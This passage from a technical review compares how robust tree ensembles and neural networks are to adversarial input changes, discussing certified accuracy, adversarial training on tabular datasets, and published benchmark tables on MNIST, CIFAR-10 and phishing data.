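A model that withstands every change within a budget also withstands the realistic ones among them, so a certificate that ignores the rules is still valid. But it may be too pessimistic, and training for it can lower accuracy by defending against impossible attacks. The certificate also doesn't cover realistic changes outside the budget, such as switching to a different card.

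Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, so its benefit has to be measured. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues trained networks on examples from PGD, which ignores relationships between features, then tested them with CAA. The table gives percentage accuracy on the critical class under CAA before and after this training.

| Network | Web addresses | Loans | Intensive care |
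|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

Training on unrealistic changes raised the score in 12 of the 15 cases, often by a lot, but some of the gains may be misleading. The scores cover only the critical class, so a network that always predicted this class would score 100% and one that never did would score 0%. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy without an attack rose from 79.7% to 98.4% on the intensive-care data and fell from 67.4% to 0% on the loans, probably because it had shifted towards a single answer on each dataset. TabTransformer's gains are more convincing because its accuracy without an attack changed by less than five points on each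 dataset.

The experiment did not include networks trained on realistic changes with the same budget, so it cannot show how much better those would have done. For trees, the closest comparison is on the Twitter data, where the best cost-aware models were more accurate, raised fewer false alarms and cost more to evade than models trained with equal L∞ budgets. But the L∞ models also used the older four-case algorithm, so the more realistic costs may explain only part of the improvement.

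## Which is more robust under the same test?

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best certified networks are now clearly more robust than the tree ensembles that Andriushchenko and Hein trained in 2019. On tabular data, no published study seems to compare robustly trained models from both families under the same test.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison uses the same training data, test inputs, feature scaling, norm and budget for both models. Scaling is easy to overlook. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 0.3. Dividing that feature by a standard deviation of 0.1 before applying the same budget reduces the allowed change to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

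Testing at one attack budget may not be enough, because the ranking can change with the budget. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) reports results for three adversarially trained networks at several budgets. On a dataset of web addresses, all three had about 83% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.25. At 0.5, the VIME network had 70% and the other two about 56%. On loan data, VIME had much lower accuracy under attack than the others at every budget.

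The models should also have similar ordinary accuracy, because robust training usually lowers it and developers can often choose how much to give up for robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained image networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and finds a substantial loss of accuracy. If a network is 90% accurate and a tree ensemble 80%, a difference in robust accuracy may only reflect how much ordinary accuracy each developer gave up.

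Finally, the test has to be strong enough for each family, which may mean using different attacks. A leaf-based search suits trees, and AutoAttack suits networks. Rajhans and Khawarey's 2026 security study doesn't meet this standard because it tested trees only with black-box attacks and networks only with gradient attacks.

Exact verification avoids this problem, but bounds can also settle a comparison. Model A is more robust than model B if

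certified accuracy of A > empirical robustness of B.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A tree ensemble with 70% certified accuracy is therefore more robust than a network whose accuracy falls to 68% under attack. If neither model's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack, these bounds don't determine which is more robust.

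### Ordinary models on two digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven ordinary models trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it.

| Model | Test error | How they found the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% | exact solver |
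| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact solver |
| Neural network (hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units) | 0.25% | attack |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | attack |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | exact solver |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact solver |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact solver |

The two tree ensembles were the least robust models under all four norms (L0, L1, L2 and L∞). Even logistic regression was more robust than both, although it made at least six times as many errors. The support vector machine appeared the most robust.

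The test was stricter for the trees than for the neural network. The solver found the smallest adversarial change for the trees, while the attacks on the network used projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L∞ and a search over single pixels under L0. These two attacks can miss a smaller change, so the network may be less robust than it looked.

The convex polytope machine helps with this problem. Its score is the difference between two maxima,

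f(x) = max_k(w_k·x) − max_k(v_k·x),

with 30 linear functions in each. This makes it equivalent to a shallow neural network, but one simple enough for the exact solver. Its robustness was very similar to that of the deeper network, and it was also harder to fool than the trees. A weak attack therefore cannot explain the whole gap between trees and networks in this study.

An earlier hypothesis was that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around each input. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely non-linear, yet were even easier to fool than neural networks. A model can therefore be vulnerable without being nearly linear, though near-linearity may still explain why networks are vulnerable.

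The ranking applies to ordinary training on one easy task. Kantchelian and colleagues also tuned every model on the test images, which makes the error rates slightly too low. Andriushchenko and Hein's results on the same two digits showed that robust training can make boosted trees far harder to fool.

### Robust trees and convolutional networks in 2019

Andriushchenko and Hein consider their method best suited to tabular data, but they found no established tabular datasets in the research on robust networks. They therefore compared their trees with published results for convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The table gives accuracies in percent and identifies each network by its training method. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

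| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network, linear relaxation | 86.5 | 73.8 | 73.1 |
| | Network, trained for easy verification | 97.3 | 92.1 | 80.7 |
| | Boosted trees | 97.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| | Network, interval bounds | 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Network, linear relaxation | 78.3 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| | Network, enlarged linear regions | 85.5 | 73.4 | 69.3 |
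| | Boosted trees | 85.9 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network, trained for easy verification | 40.5 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| | Network, linear relaxation | 28.7 | – | 21.8 |
| | Boosted trees | 41.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| | Network, learned verifier | 40.6 | 32.3 | 29.2 |
| | Network, interval bounds | 49.5 | 34.8 | 32.0 |

For the trees, the attack and the certificate gave the same figure on all three datasets, so their robust accuracy is known exactly. The networks' robust accuracy lies between the figures in the last two columns.

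The trees are clearly more robust in three of the nine comparisons with networks: both on Fashion-MNIST, and the one with the linear-relaxation network on MNIST. The interval-bound networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the learned-verifier network on CIFAR-10 are clearly more robust than the trees. The remaining three comparisons are undecided.

The network trained for easy verification on MNIST is one of the undecided cases. Andriushchenko and Hein say that their trees outperform it, and the trees do have higher certified accuracy (87.5% against 80.7%). But attacks lowered the network's accuracy only to 92.1%, so the network may be more robust.

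Some of these pairs have almost the same accuracy without an attack, which makes them fairer comparisons. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees' accuracy was within half a percentage point of the better network's, and the trees were at least 3.4 points more robust. On CIFAR-10, the trees' accuracy was within one point of that of the network with the learned verifier, and the network was at least 3.9 points more robust.

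Andriushchenko and Hein took the close results as a sign that certified training restricted networks too much. Their trees test one pixel at a time, which is a crude way to recognise an object, yet several certified networks did no better.

### Certified networks since 2019

Certified networks have improved since then, partly through new designs. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the usual weighted sum in each unit with a distance,

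u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

If no input to such a unit changes by more than ε, its output cannot change by more than ε. The same is true of every later layer and of the final class scores. A correct answer is therefore certified if its score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), is another design with this built-in limit. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) later improved SortNet by adding artificially generated training images.

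Other researchers have kept ordinary ReLU networks and changed the training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and train a second network of the same design to minimise

(1 − α)·D + α·U.

D measures how far the new network's predictions on attacked images are from the teacher's predictions on the original images. U is the upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed using interval bounds. The weight α sets the balance between copying the teacher and being easy to certify.

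The table gives only certified accuracies, in percent.

| Model | Year | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 2019 | 87.5 | 25.3 |
| L∞-distance network | 2021 | 93.1 | 35.4 |
| SortNet | 2022 | 93.4 | 40.4 |
| SortNet with generated images | 2023 | – | 41.8 |
| ReLU network with a teacher | 2026 | 94.0 | 35.8 |

Because the figures for the trees are exact, the networks' accuracy under attack is higher by at least 6.5 percentage points on MNIST and 16.5 on CIFAR-10. But the networks are also more accurate without an attack. On CIFAR-10, SortNet with generated images had an accuracy of 54.8% without an attack, compared with 41.5% for the trees. It still kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack, at least 76% compared with 61%.

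The 2019 result for trees on Fashion-MNIST is harder to update because Melis and colleagues tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet instead. Networks have improved so much on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the trees' lead on Fashion-MNIST may not have lasted.

### Networks that have no certificate

The highest robustness figures for networks come from adversarial training and are supported only by tests with attacks. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network, a very large one trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, had 73.7% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 and 93.7% ordinary accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first.

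This figure is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower, so it does not belong in the table of certificates. For example, the second entry on the leaderboard adds an operation to the leading network that zeroes out small variations in its internal values. Its accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered it to 73.1%, below the leader's.

Verifiers cannot yet certify networks of this kind. Melis and colleagues tried to verify their adversarially trained teachers, which are far smaller than the leading network. On CIFAR-10, one teacher had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that adversarially trained networks are still more accurate and harder to attack than networks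 trained for certification.

MNIST is a partial exception, because Melis and colleagues' certified network had 94.6% accuracy under AutoAttack there, compared with 93.8% for its teacher. Training for certificates can therefore have an advantage with neural networks too, as it did with trees.

RobustBench has no similar figure for trees. Its published rules exclude models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, as it is for standard tree ensembles.

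### Trees and networks on the same table

The 2024 study of Constrained Adaptive Attack comes closest to a direct comparison on tabular data. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the study's ordinary trees and networks on phishing addresses. The attack here uses only its genetic search because its gradient step cannot run on trees.

| Model | No attack | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet (network) | 93.4 | 17.5 |
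| XGBoost | 97.4 | 27.3 |
| Random forest | 96.2 | 52.7 |
| STG (network) | 93.3 | 58.2 |

Neither family is more robust under this test. The two networks' scores differ by 41 percentage points and the two tree ensembles' by 25, so a model's family is a weak guide to its robustness. The scores are also upper bounds from a short search, and a longer search could lower them by different amounts.

The study trained its networks for robustness but not its trees. TabularBench also lacks robustly trained trees, since it compares only networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their cost-aware trees only with other trees.

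Combining results from these separate lines of research would not fill the gap. Studies of robust trees mostly use an L∞ budget and let the attacker change each feature independently, while the network studies use an L2 budget and require the changed record to satisfy the dataset's constraints.

Two papers from 2026 compare networks with other kinds of model on tabular data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests a plain network against two kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples. Under CaFA, an attack that follows rules it extracts from the data, the kernel machines were more robust on the phishing and bank marketing datasets, but the network was clearly more robust on the Adult income data. However, the accuracies include only attacked records that obey the rules, so the models may have been scored on different records.

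*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) trains logistic regression, a network and a transformer on the same loan data. It scores how well each model ranks borrowers by risk, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. After adversarial training, logistic regression scored about 0.95 on attacked data, the network up to 0.96 and the transformer up to 0.98.

These scores call for caution because logistic regression scored only 0.90 with ordinary training and no attack, and an attack should make the task harder. The scores may be this high because the attacked test data targeted a different model. Gradient attacks also use the true label to choose their changes, so a model trained on similar changes may learn to recognise the label from the attack itself. Running a new attack on each trained model would be a better test.

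*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) compares trees with networks trained for robustness, and its authors knew of no earlier comparison. But it studies how accuracy varies between groups of people, not how models perform when an attacker changes the input.

We still lack a comparison of robustly trained trees and networks on the same tables, under the same norm and budget. One suitable dataset is ijcnn1, which has 91,701 test rows and on which Chen, Zhang and colleagues have already trained robust trees. Their breast-cancer dataset would be much less useful because it has only 137 test rows, so a single row changes the result by 0.7 percentage points.

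### Model family, data and research effort

The leading networks belong to a different model family from the 2019 trees, but they have also benefited from years of further work, and the tests use images.

Research effort alone can produce large differences. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, the best certified accuracy in the tables above rose from 32.0% for the interval-bound network in 2019 to 41.8% for SortNet in 2023. That 9.8-point gain is larger than the trees' 6.7-point deficit in 2019. Trees have received less attention. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that most methods and benchmarks still focus on images, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found only 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models.

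Some of this effort would be hard to transfer to trees. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adding 300 million synthetic ones would make the training set about 6,000 times larger. The training time of Andriushchenko and Hein's method is quadratic in the size of the training set, so it would take about 36 million times as long. Only a method that scales better, such as GROOT, could use that much data.

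The type of data matters too. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which suits robust thresholds. Pixels in a colour photograph take many intermediate values, and one pixel gives little information about the object, but a network can combine hundreds of them in a single unit. These differences may explain why the trees trail the best certified network by much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In tabular data, a single column, such as payment amount, can be informative on its own, so the networks' advantage on photographs may not carry over.

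Model family most clearly affects verification. In 2019, the certificates for trees matched the attack results exactly, while those for networks differed from the attack results by as much as 11 points. Melis and colleagues have since reduced this gap to less than one point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only for networks trained to be certified.
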